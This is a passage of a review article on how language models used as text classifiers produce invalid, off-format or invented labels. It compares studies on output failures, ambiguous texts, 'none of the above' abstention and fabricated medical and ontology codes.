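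The in-context prompt also had worked examples and produced no parsing errors, so worked examples alone don't explain the failures either. Madhavan and colleagues say the few-shot examples added prefixes and extra text. The model probably copied the layout of its examples. If so, rewriting them would fix most of the problem. The researchers tested one model and did not try structured output, a setting that makes a model return its answer in a fixed data format.

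### Small models and the penalized F1 score

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) also compared prompts with and without examples, this time on small models. The task was to label security threats to 5G phone networks with STRIDE, a standard list of six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A threat could belong to several categories. The eight models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Four were general-purpose Llama models, and four were versions with extra training on telecommunications or cybersecurity.

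The researchers read every response themselves. They accepted responses with extra explanation as long as these contained a clear set of labels, including one that cited a technical standard the researchers could not find. They rejected blank answers, computer code without a label, categories from outside STRIDE, and explanations that contradicted the label. One rejected answer listed two identification numbers for a phone as separate threats, with a note that neither belonged to STRIDE.

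To combine validity with correctness, they used a penalized F1 score. The ordinary F1 score suits tasks where a text can have several labels. It depends on the number of correct labels the model assigned ($TP$), wrong labels it assigned ($FP$) and correct labels it missed ($FN$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The penalized version multiplies this by the share of valid outputs:

$$\text{penalized } F_1 = F_1 \times (1 - \text{invalid output rate})$$

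The penalty can greatly change a configuration's rank. With greedy decoding and a few-shot prompt, the telecommunications version of Llama 3.2 1B gave an invalid answer for four of the six threats. For the other two, it assigned three correct labels and one wrong label and missed one correct label, for an F1 score of 6/8, or 75%. This was the highest score among the 26 greedy configurations before the penalty, which reduced it to 25%, the third lowest.

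Multiplying this way is the same as counting invalid outputs as wrong for accuracy, but not for F1. The four threats with invalid answers had ten correct labels in total. If each invalid answer counts as an empty list, the model has missed 11 labels instead of 1, and its F1 score is 6/(6 + 1 + 11), or 33%. The penalized score is therefore a convenient convention, and here it is lower than the score from counting the labels as missed.

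The penalty for invalid answers is less suitable for repeated sampling. Pourhanifeh and colleagues also sampled ten answers per threat and kept the categories that appeared in at least half of them. With a few-shot prompt in plain text, the cybersecurity model Foundation-Sec-8B gave 25 invalid answers out of 60. Every threat still received a final set of labels, and the F1 score of 65% was the highest of any sampled configuration. The penalty lowered that score to 38%, although the vote had already made up for the invalid answers.

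Across configurations, model size had the largest effect on how often answers were invalid. With greedy decoding, 1 of 84 answers from the 8-billion-parameter models was invalid, compared with 5 of 36 from the 3-billion models and 10 of 36 from the 1-billion models. Specialist training made no visible difference: 6 of 60 answers were invalid with it and 10 of 96 without it.

Worked examples had little effect under greedy decoding, where 7 of 78 zero-shot answers and 9 of 78 few-shot answers were invalid. Under sampling, adding examples raised the number of invalid answers from 58 to 142 out of 780, and the 1-billion-parameter models produced 60 of the 84 extra failures. Examples can therefore increase failures, at least in very small models, but no increase here was close to 37-fold.

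Chat templates also affected how often models gave invalid answers. A chat template is the arrangement of markers that separates instructions, user messages and replies in a chat model's training data. For the five models that had one, greedy decoding produced 2 invalid answers out of 60 with the template and 9 out of 60 without it. Sending an open model plain text without its template can therefore cause invalid outputs that have little to do with the task.

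The individual rates in this study deserve little weight, because each greedy configuration labeled only six threats. One failure moves the rate by 16.67 percentage points. A model with a true failure rate of 39% would label all six threats without a failure about one time in twenty.

### Rates in newer models

Cook and Song tested eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five data sets with 3 to 151 labels each. They counted a response as an error if their parser could not extract an answer from it. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the error rate was 0.22% for the smallest model, E2B, and 0.01% for the 31-billion-parameter model. Smaller models generally made more errors, although some mid-sized Qwen models were exceptions. Cook and Song plot the other models' error rates but do not list the exact numbers.

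Their appendix allows a rough check on the rest by comparing free generation with constrained decoding, which lets the model produce only permitted labels. Under greedy decoding, both methods should give the same output whenever the free response is just a permitted label. So when one is right and the other wrong, the free response almost certainly contained something besides the bare label.

For Llama 3.2 1B on a set of banking questions with 77 labels, the two versions differed in this way on at least 13% of the texts. The free response was correct in most of those cases, so the parser had found the right label inside a response that departed from the requested form. Gemma 4 E2B reached 3.1% on one data set. Apart from E2B and the two small Llama models, none of the remaining eight models exceeded 0.7% on any data set. These figures are minimums because they exclude texts on which both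 versions were right or both were wrong. They suggest that format drift is much more common than unreadable output in the smallest models, and that a good parser hides most of it.

Cook and Song used a single prompt for each method and data set, so their results can't rule out the prompt effects that Atreja and colleagues found. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) shows that such effects still occur in some models. It compared answers written as full labels with those written as codes on several fact-checking data sets. On two of them, FEVER and FEVEROUS, a Qwen model almost never gave an invalid answer with either form. For a Llama model, the better form depended on the data set. On FEVER, 8.25% of observations were invalid with full labels and 6.52% with codes, while on FEVEROUS, 8.16% were invalid with full labels and 13.97% with codes.

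Much stronger models still have trouble with more demanding formats. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. The models answered questions in three steps: identify the people and things mentioned, collect facts about them, and write an answer. The prompt for each step contained a schema, a formal description of the required fields, with limits on their length and form. A program checked every response and returned any error to the model, which had up to three more attempts.

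Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, produced 878 of these failures and failed 66.1% of its attempts. The other models' failure rates ranged from 3.5% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol to 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

In 60.5% of the failures, the model wrapped its answer in a code fence, a pair of markers that chat programs use to display computer code, even though the prompt forbade it. Haiku 4.5 did this on all 475 of its first attempts. After the program returned an error, Haiku 4.5 did it on 165 of the second attempts and none of the later ones. Removing the fence made only 48% of the fenced answers valid, because most of the others also exceeded a length limit.

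The remaining failures were mainly over-long fields and badly formed identifiers. A value outside a fixed list of options, the closest equivalent of an out-of-set label, was the main error in only 8 failures, or 0.2% of all attempts. Two of the three steps contained such lists, including one that asked whether each item was a person, a place, an organization, a concept or something else.

Newer models did not always make fewer format errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used a code fence in 502 attempts, but the newer Sonnet 5 used one in 41 of 313. GPT-4o returned the schema itself, rather than a filled-in version, in 29 of its 40 failures, but none of the GPT-5.6 models did this.

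The number of failures depends on how strict the requirement is as well as on the model. When Verma rechecked the same 178 stored responses from Sonnet 4.6 against looser length limits, failures fell from 28 to 10.

Verma also tried two other prompts on Haiku 4.5. The failure rate was 52.4% with a more forceful instruction about format and 50.0% with a prompt that showed one correctly and one incorrectly formatted answer, compared with 64.9% for the original prompt. These tests used fewer questions and came after the main runs, so the differences may not be entirely due to the wording. Still, the results fit the idea that models copy the layout of an example, which helps if the layout is right and probably explains the *FLARE* failures.

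### Why the rates are not directly comparable

The next table compares these studies with *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, in which 32 models judged how much responsibility or blame a person deserved, and *Beyond Consensus* (2025), in which 14 models judged whether other models' outputs were valid. For Atreja and colleagues, it includes only the prompts that asked for a label. For Pourhanifeh and colleagues, it combines the greedy-decoding results for each model size.

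| Study | Models | Task | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atreja and colleagues | ChatGPT, PaLM2, Falcon7b | Four tasks, 2 to 9 labels | No single permitted label found | ChatGPT 0–0.1%; PaLM2 0.4–81%; Falcon7b 13–28% |
| Madhavan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Six types of manipulation | No valid response in six runs | 1.4%, 4.9% or 52.9%, by prompt |
| *Beyond Consensus* | 14 models | Valid or invalid | No label obtained | 9.7% overall |
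| Pourhanifeh and colleagues | Eight Llama-based models | Six types of threat | No clear, consistent labels, judged by hand | 1% (8 billion parameters), 14% (3 billion), 28% (1 billion) |
| *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* | One Qwen, one Llama | Fact-checking (FEVER and FEVEROUS) | Either of two answers invalid | Qwen 0–0.1%; Llama 6.5–14% |
| *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* | 32 models | Four levels of responsibility or blame | Invalid prediction | 1.5% overall |
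| Cook and Song | Eleven open models | Five data sets, 3 to 151 labels | Parser cannot extract an answer | 0.01–0.22% within Gemma 4 |
| Verma | Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models | Three-step question answering | Any violation of the schema | 3.5–66.1% |

The same response can be valid in one study and invalid in another. "Classification: Conspiracy" failed in *FLARE*, but the string search that Atreja and colleagues used would have accepted it. Verma's program would have rejected it, as it would any text outside the required structure. Studies also differ in how they treat scores. If a model gives its labels weights that add up to 0.9, Atreja and colleagues count the response as noncompliant. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a test of models that simulate survey answers, rescales such weights to add up to 1 and counts the response as valid.

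Studies also differ in the unit they count. Suppose a model gives an invalid response 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. A study that counts single responses will report 5%. One that flags a pair of answers when either is invalid will report 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. One that requires six failures in a row will report practically zero, since 0.05⁶ is about 16 in a billion. These differences are smaller in practice because real failures tend to recur on the same texts, as they did on the 13 unanswered texts in *FLARE*. If the model always failed on the same 5% of texts, a count of single responses and a count of six failures in a row would both give 5%. Verma's figures also count retries as separate attempts. Of the first attempts alone, 24.3% failed.

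Averages over many models can hide which models fail most. Without Haiku 4.5, the overall failure rate in Verma would be 9.3% instead of 28.2%. *Beyond Consensus* reports an overall missing-label rate of 9.7%, but fewer missing labels from its larger models.

The size of the model and the complexity of the requested output account for much of the difference between studies. ChatGPT's rate was 0.1% or less in 2023 when the prompt asked only for a label, while two of the highest rates in 2026 come from models with a billion parameters and from a demanding schema. In the table, rates range from 28% for Falcon7b in 2023 to 0.01% for Gemma 4 31B in 2026, but this is weak evidence of steady progress because no experiment here holds both model size and output complexity constant while comparing older models with newer ones.

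## Tests with ambiguous texts and texts that fit no label

Most of the experiments described so far used texts that had one correct label. Real collections also contain texts that fit several labels or none. At the support desk, "Why did you charge me for a parcel that never came?" fits *billing* and *delivery* about equally well. "Any update?" contains too little information to support any label. "Are you hiring drivers?" is clear, but it isn't about billing, delivery or a technical problem.

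A good response depends on the text. Either label is defensible for the missing parcel, the customer who wrote "Any update?" has to give more information, and the job inquiry needs an option such as "none of these". Researchers also test these cases differently. For texts with several reasonable readings, they mostly compare a model's labels with those of several people. To test texts that fit no label, they usually take a question with a known answer and remove that answer from the options.

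### Texts that people label differently

When careful readers label a text differently, the text or the label definitions may be ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 14 yes-or-no labeling tasks from political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes, and drew 100 texts for each. Each of the three labeled every text without discussing it with the others. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, labeled the same texts using the same written instructions.

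For each text, the researchers set one person's label aside. They called the text clear if the other two people agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. In the seven tasks on which people agreed most, the models' average agreement with the third person was 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the other seven tasks, it was 0.81 on clear texts and 0.65 on ambiguous ones. Some of the texts counted as ambiguous may be clear ones that one person mislabeled, since a single mistake is enough to make two people disagree.

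The models also disagreed with each other more on texts that divided people. If $p$ is the share of models that answer yes, the measure of disagreement is

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed and 0.250 on the rest. A vote of 11 models to 2 gives 0.26, so even on texts that divided people, the models leaned heavily towards one label on average. Comparing two models' labels on such a text would usually show a match and give no sign that people disagree about it.

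The problem is often unclear instructions. In one task about an adversary's domestic politics, the three people agreed only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, their agreement rose to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions, as Falcon7b did when Atreja and colleagues added definitions.

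For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range. Suppose 30 out of 100 texts are clearly about taxes, 50 clearly aren't, and 20 could be read either way. The share about taxes is then between 30% and 50%. A model that must label every text yes or no produces a single figure, which hides that uncertainty.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can predict that people will disagree. They asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what share of annotators would answer yes to questions from five data sets: one on hate speech, one on preferences between chatbot answers, and three on emotions, drawn from the GoEmotions collection. Part of the test used only contested items, on which the minority had between a third and a half of the votes.

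On those items the true share is always within 17 percentage points of 50%, so a program that always answered "half" would be off by no more than that. The models' estimates, averaged over model sizes, were off by 19 to 29 points. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because nothing in their input indicated that every item was contested. Still, it suggests that their estimates often showed broad agreement where there was none, or put the majority on the wrong side.

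Ni and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason on problems with checkable answers makes it worse at predicting disagreement, but their averages support a narrower claim. When the prompt had no worked examples, the reasoning-trained models (DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions) had larger errors on all five data sets than ordinary chat models that reasoned step by step. On four of the five, however, they had smaller errors than the same chat models had when answering directly. In 85% of the cases the researchers read closely, the reasoning-trained models reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

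Training on majority labels can make a model more accurate but worse at representing disagreement. *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ChaosNLI, a data set in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The paper compared the human votes with the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B wrote for the three labels, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

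| Training | Accuracy | Distance from human votes |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 60% | 0.375 |
| Majority label | 70% | 0.477 |
| All votes, with extra weight on contested items | 77% | 0.181 |

So a model can learn about disagreement without becoming less accurate, though this was only one fairly small model. Majority-label training was also not always harmful, since it reduced the distance from 0.640 to 0.580 on a set of emotional speech recordings.

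Changing the prompt can also change the labels that both models and people give. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same prompt changes in two tasks, rating offensiveness and naming emotions. Replacing the labels with synonyms or a different scale changed both groups' answers. Reversing the order of the labels generally affected the models more, but it also had a statistically significant effect on people's offensiveness ratings. Nakamura and colleagues found that small prompt changes altered most models' labels more on texts that people disagree about. A label that changes with the prompt is therefore some evidence that the text is ambiguous, but the change may also reflect the order of the options.

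The method of Li and colleagues also shows how research on ambiguity can exclude off-task outputs. They wanted 100 readable answers for every combination of text, prompt and model. They discarded unreadable answers and dropped a text if 500 attempts did not produce 100 readable ones. This probably removed texts to which a model gave a valid label less than about a fifth of the time.

### Recognizing ambiguous and incomplete texts

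A model might label an ambiguous text without comment but still be able to identify the ambiguity when asked. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, using 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences and rewritten versions that each allow only one reading. One of the ambiguous sentences can mean either that the police found that a door had no lock or that they found that nobody had locked it.

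Eight open models were right 38% to 66% of the time when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous. A small classifier trained on part of the data was right 95% of the time, although it may have learned to spot the style of the rewritten sentences. Reasoning models often called clear sentences ambiguous. Yet when asked what a sentence meant, the eight models gave only 27% to 40% of the readings that people had listed. Telling them that the sentence was ambiguous made almost no difference.

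These results may partly reflect different ideas of what counts as ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1, the largest model, scored 63 on a measure that weights the ambiguous and clear classes equally, and 87 when the prompt included similar sentences with their answers. The small classifier scored 92.

There is less evidence about texts with too little content. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses logic problems in which a model reads some facts and judges whether a conclusion is true. When the facts do not settle this, the correct answer is "Unknown". Three recent models chose "Unknown" much more often for these problems than for those with a definite answer, so they could often detect missing information when the prompt offered that option. A prompt that asks a model to label support messages only as *billing*, *delivery*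 or *technical* does not offer it.

No study appears to have counted off-task outputs while varying how ambiguous the texts are and keeping the labels and prompt the same. Pourhanifeh and colleagues sorted invalid outputs by type, but they linked them to small models and missing chat templates rather than to ambiguous texts. *TIPS* counts invalid answers in a test with clear and ambiguous questions, but the model's task in that test is to say whether the question is ambiguous. The remaining evidence consists of scattered examples, such as the few *FLARE* texts that the model called incomplete.

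The Chinese sentences would suit such an experiment because each ambiguous sentence comes with clear versions. A researcher could give a model all the versions with the same label set and count the invalid responses to each. Without an experiment like that, the idea that ambiguity causes off-task output is plausible but unproven.

### Removing the correct label

The best-known test of texts that fit no label is Know-No, a benchmark from *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024). One part has 1,000 questions from bank customers and 77 possible intents. Another has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about stories for elementary-school children. The researchers gave models each question with the correct answer among the options and then without it. When the correct answer was missing, they either listed "none-of-them" as an option, mentioned it in the instructions, or didn't mention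 it. Four people also answered questions about the stories.

The table shows how often the people and three of the five models were right. After the removal, an answer of "none-of-them" counted as correct. When the prompt didn't mention that answer, the researchers read the responses themselves and also accepted a correct answer that was not on the list.

| Test and prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B | People |
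|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stories:** correct answer listed | 98.67% | 98.26% | 94.23% | 100% |
| Removed, "none-of-them" listed | 80.17% | 49.83% | 43.10% | 96% |
| Removed, "none-of-them" in instructions | 80.40% | 62.17% | 3.83% | 97% |
| Removed, no mention | 41.30% | 60.30% | 50.10% | 93% |
| **Banking:** correct label listed | 69.40% | 65.75% | 42.53% | not tested |
| Removed, "none-of-them" listed | 1.83% | 0.90% | 2.13% | not tested |
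| Removed, "none-of-them" in instructions | 6.17% | 5.30% | 2.90% | not tested |
| Removed, no mention | 1.60% | 2.00% | 8.50% | not tested |

The models are from 2024, so the percentages matter less now than the difference between the two tests. GPT-4o usually detected that the answer was missing on the stories if the prompt mentioned the possibility, but it almost never did on the banking questions.

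Some of the banking answers may have been defensible. One customer writes, "An unauthorized payment is in my app", and the intents include "card_payment_not_recognised" and "pending_card_payment". If the better label is missing, a clerk who has to send the message somewhere might reasonably pick the other. The labels are also hard to tell apart when all are present. GPT-4o disagreed with the reference label on 30.6% of the questions in the ordinary test. Removing a label the model wouldn't have chosen gives it no new reason to abstain, so it would probably have failed on those questions anyway.

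That still leaves about two-thirds of the questions, for which GPT-4o chose the reference label when it was offered and another label when it wasn't. Nobody gave the banking questions to people, so it is unknown how many of those substitutes a person would have accepted. The stories are better evidence of a real weakness, because their answer options rarely overlap and people nearly always noticed that the correct one was missing.

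An experiment with photographs also suggests that similar options make abstention harder. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), models that read images as well as text often failed to choose "none of the above" when the correct answer was missing. They almost always chose it on an easy set of dog pictures, where the wrong options came from unrelated subjects. By the same reasoning, a support-desk model should reject all three labels more easily for "Are you hiring drivers?" than for a question about a gift card, which slightly resembles a billing question.

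Some responses in Know-No were better than any listed option. When the correct answer to a story question was "Rick" and the options were Bob, James and Stephanie, some models wrote "D. Rick", adding a fourth option. Others wrote "C. Rick", although C was Stephanie. A parser that looks for a permitted answer would reject "D. Rick". If it reads only the letter, it would record "C. Rick" as *Stephanie*, a permitted but wrong answer. Human test-takers also supplied missing answers, but never with a letter.

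Llama 3 looks especially inconsistent, at least partly because of the scoring rules. On the stories, it was right 50.10% of the time when the prompt did not mention "none-of-them" and 3.83% of the time when the instructions did. The researchers observed that the open models often wrote their own answer even when told about "none-of-them", but such answers earned credit only when the prompt did not mention it. Memory may also have helped Llama 3 with the banking labels. It kept writing underscores in the label names after the researchers replaced them with hyphens, which suggests that it had seen the data set in training.

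### Newer tests with no valid option

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, ran a similar test on 28 models with exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. Replacing the correct answer with "None of the above" lowered scores by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Replacing a wrong answer instead changed scores little. Tam and colleagues tried to leave out questions with a wrong option close to the correct answer, because that option becomes a reasonable choice once the correct answer is gone. In one such question, the correct answer is "a fetus" and another option is "an embryo".

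The drop was smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the answer to a mathematical problem and then find that it is not among the options, whereas in ethics it has to weigh each option. Classifying a customer's message is more like answering an ethics question. People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is correct. In one study of students that Tam and colleagues cite, the average score was 0.418 on those questions and 0.614 on ordinary ones.

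Stronger models also choose invalid options, even when the prompt tells them to abstain if no option is valid. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, from October 2026, tested this with 1,118 mathematics questions from which the correct option had been removed. The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer and none for abstaining, and deducted 1 point for a wrong answer. The share of responses that chose an invalid option ranged from 9.9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 52.2% for GPT-4.1-nano. It was 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

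Each model made these errors even on questions that it had answered correctly in every run of the ordinary test, so weak mathematics doesn't explain them. On those questions, GPT-5 chose an invalid option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time. GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option in 14.4% of responses to the mathematics questions and in 46.5% of responses to 340 questions on mixed subjects, although the two sets differ in more than subject.

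The wording of the prompt mattered more than the size of the penalty. On questions it had reliably answered before, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option 31.2% of the time when the prompt stated only the scoring. The rate fell to 9.1% when the prompt also said there might be no valid option. Changing the penalty from half a point to 2 points made almost no difference for most models.

All of those penalties were mild, however. As in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, each penalty implies a confidence threshold above which guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. With 4 points for a correct answer, the threshold is only 1/5 for a penalty of 1 point and 1/3 for a penalty of 2 points. A model certain that no option is valid should abstain at any penalty, but one with some doubt about its calculation could still gain by guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how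 models would respond to a severe penalty.

### Invented bacteria

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on 200 made-up names of bacteria, including "Amber Field", "*Solispira lumina*" and "*Mycobacterium ferrum*", which joins a real genus to an invented species. They asked the models whether the available knowledge about each species was limited, moderate or extensive, and told them to answer NA if the name did not belong to a real species.

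Of 11,399 responses, 7,526 (66%) were NA, 3,835 (33.6%) gave an unsupported rating, and 38 (0.3%) failed or returned no result. Unsupported ratings were about 100 times as common as failures, and the compliance rate was 99.7%. The testing software retried badly formed answers, so more responses may have failed on the first attempt.

The share of names that received a rating ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 rated 2.5% of the names and Grok 4 rated 4%. Newer and larger models generally look better in these examples, although gpt-5-nano is the smallest model of its family.

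Telling a model to answer NA did not always stop it from rating the names. Llama 3 8B rated 98% of them with a short prompt that lacked the instruction and 97.5% with a longer prompt that included it. It rated 74% with a third prompt, which included the instruction and also defined the ratings in detail, for example by the number of scientific articles about a species.

This test depends on knowledge more than most text classification does. A model can classify "Are you hiring drivers?" as unrelated to billing from the message alone. But nothing in the name "*Solispira lumina*" shows that it is invented, so identifying it as fake requires knowledge of which species exist, or at least detecting that the name is unfamiliar.

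### Too much abstention

A model that always answered NA would get a perfect score on the invented bacteria, so a test also needs texts that have a correct label. In a separate test on real species, gpt-5-nano and GPT-4 answered NA about twice as often as other models. NA may be a fair answer for a species about which a model has no information, but part of gpt-5-nano's success with the invented names could come from a general tendency to answer NA.

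Giving models a "none of the above" option can lead them to abstain needlessly. The Know-No study replaced a wrong option with "none-of-them" and left the correct one in place. GPT-4o's accuracy on the stories hardly changed, but Llama 3's accuracy on a hard test about equations in scientific papers fell from 30.3% to 15.3%. In the experiment with photographs, one model's accuracy at identifying birds fell from 61.4% to 55.7% with a "none of the above" option added.

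Ling and colleagues found a much larger effect. When they added "Unknown" as an answer option to logic problems whose answer was either true or false, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One response included an explanation that "Cerulean" would serve as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option therefore seems to make models more likely to abstain, whatever it is called.

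Adding an "Unknown" option to exam questions with four options had little effect. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because the models chose "Unknown" on at most 7.4% of the questions in LogiQA, a hard set on which their accuracy was 51% to 73% without the extra option. The finding may therefore matter most for classifiers with two labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". In the Gemma family, larger instruction-trained models abstained less.

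Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have answered many of the problems on which they abstained. After the researchers removed "Unknown" and asked again, the models got about 66% of those problems right, compared with 50% for random guessing. That isn't a large margin. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the problems and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

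An accuracy of 66% gives $k = 0.32$. On this simple assumption, the models knew the answer to about a third of the problems on which they abstained and would have been guessing on the rest. The test scored abstentions as mistakes because every problem had an answer, but a user might prefer an abstention to a guess.

Training can make a model better at choosing "none of the above", but at a cost. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with that option, using pairs of correct and incorrect responses. When "none of the above" was correct, the model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. When it was one of the wrong options, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. If a share $u$ of questions has no correct option on the list, training improves overall accuracy only when

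$$0.292\,u > 0.094\,(1-u)$$

which means that $u$ must be above about 24%. A support desk where only one message in twenty fits no label would get fewer correct answers from the trained model.

A needless abstention and an unsupported label lower accuracy equally, but one may be worse than the other for the support desk. Suppose staff spend one minute sorting out each abstention and ten minutes sorting out each wrong label. If all the accuracy lost in training came from needless abstentions, the trained model would save time when more than about 3% of messages fitted no label.

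## Audits of invented codes in medical and occupational coding

ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, has more than 14,000 codes. That list is hard to fit in a prompt, so a coding system may leave it out and rely on the codes the model saw in training. The model then has to generate a code such as "U07.1" without a list to choose from, and may produce one that does not exist.

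Checking codes against the official list catches invented codes but not real codes that do not fit the text, so an audit has to count the two errors separately.

### Codes that a model has to remember

Unlike a label such as *billing*, most codes don't describe their own meaning. In the Gene Ontology, a catalog of what genes do, "kidney development" is GO:0001822 and "kidney morphogenesis" is GO:0060993. A model can't work out these numbers from the words, so it must have learned them from its training data. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) asked four models for the identifiers of concepts in the Gene Ontology, ICD-10 and two other collections. GPT-4 did best, but the models had memorized only a small fraction of the identifiers correctly, mainly those for concepts that appear often on the web.

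*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, 2025) found that exposure to an identifier best predicted whether a model would recall it, and that models almost always failed on terms nobody uses. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) cites an accuracy of 8% for GPT-4o on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a list of more than 18,000 signs of disease.

A wrong code can still be a real one. GO:0060219 refers to the development of light-sensitive cells in the eye, but changing one digit gives GO:0060519, which concerns cell adhesion in the developing prostate. Other errors produce codes that look real but don't exist. In *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding*, Annareddy, Noori and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on synthetic dental notes and found that it invented codes such as "CDT-K0409". Genuine codes have the same layout but use D in place of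 K, as in CDT-D2140 for an amalgam filling.

A nonexistent code is an out-of-set label, while a real code used wrongly can be either a misclassification or an unsupported label.

How often a wrong code exists depends on the classification. Gene Ontology numbers have seven digits, which allows 10 million combinations, but Bombieri and colleagues counted only 42,854 concepts, so a random number would almost never match one. ICPC-2, a classification for primary care, uses a letter for one of 17 chapters and then two digits. About 1,300 of the roughly 1,700 possible codes are in use, so a random code would exist about three times in four. Models don't pick at random, but a low rate of nonexistent codes is still less reassuring in ICPC-2 than in the Gene Ontology.

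A model can also name the right concept but give it the wrong identifier. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to describe photographs of patients using terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology. Of the 117 terms it gave, 40 were fabricated and 67 had incorrect identifiers, so at least 27 were real terms with the wrong identifier. These rates don't carry over to text classification because the inputs were images, but the distinction between invented terms and wrong identifiers still applies.

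### Choosing primary-care codes from search results

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search engine finds a few dozen codes whose descriptions resemble the text, and the prompt lists only those. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models this way on ICPC-2, using 437 short expressions in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a coding search engine. Experienced coders had marked the acceptable codes for each expression. An expression could have several acceptable codes; "chest pain", for example, has separate codes for heart, muscle, respiratory and unspecified pain.

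The search engine compared each expression with 73,563 phrases that already had codes and returned the closest 10, 20, 50 or 100 (and 200 for some models). The model was prompted to return one code between two tags, or an empty answer if no result was good enough.

The researchers scored the models with F1, but they counted a missed code only when a model gave no answer although the search results contained an acceptable one. A system that always answers therefore never misses a code, which makes the scores look high. Simply taking the first search result, with no language model involved, scored 0.80. That corresponds to 294 acceptable codes and 143 unacceptable ones:

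$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 294}{2 \times 294 + 143 + 0} = 0.804$$

So an F1 of 0.80 here means that the first result was right for 67% of the expressions.

GPT-4o scored 0.43 when recalling codes without search results. Adding them raised its score by between 0.27 and 0.31, according to the article. An earlier version, *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025), lists scores of 0.76 to 0.81 for GPT-4o with search results, which would make the gain 0.33 to 0.38. On either set of figures, most of the performance came from the search engine, since even the best model, GPT-4.5-preview, scored 0.87, only 0.07 above the baseline of taking the first search result. With 100 candidates, 81% of the codes it gave were acceptable.

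De Almeida and colleagues found that, among responses in the required format, the rate of nonexistent codes "tended to zero in most models", and most models also kept to the codes in the search results. The preprint attributed the low rate to the search results, but the published article presents this as a hypothesis because the study did not test it. The article does not give the rate for GPT-4o without search results, which would be needed to settle the question. Most well-formed ICPC-2 codes exist, so the classification itself may partly explain the low rate.

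It was mainly the smallest models that failed to use the required format. Models with more than 4 billion parameters used it in at least 93.9% of responses, while Llama 3.2 1B used it in only 1.5%. Many of that model's failures may have been format drift. In their preprint's appendix, de Almeida and colleagues print its response to the Portuguese term for a stroke. The response contains an acceptable code, K90, but puts it inside the opening tag instead of after it.

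For "surdez" (deafness), the model wrote a short essay saying that conductive deafness affects the ability to drive, apparently because it confused two meanings of "condução", conduction and driving. The essay ends with the acceptable code H86, again inside the tag. A lenient parser would have accepted the code and ignored the fabricated content.

### Procedure codes for brain surgery

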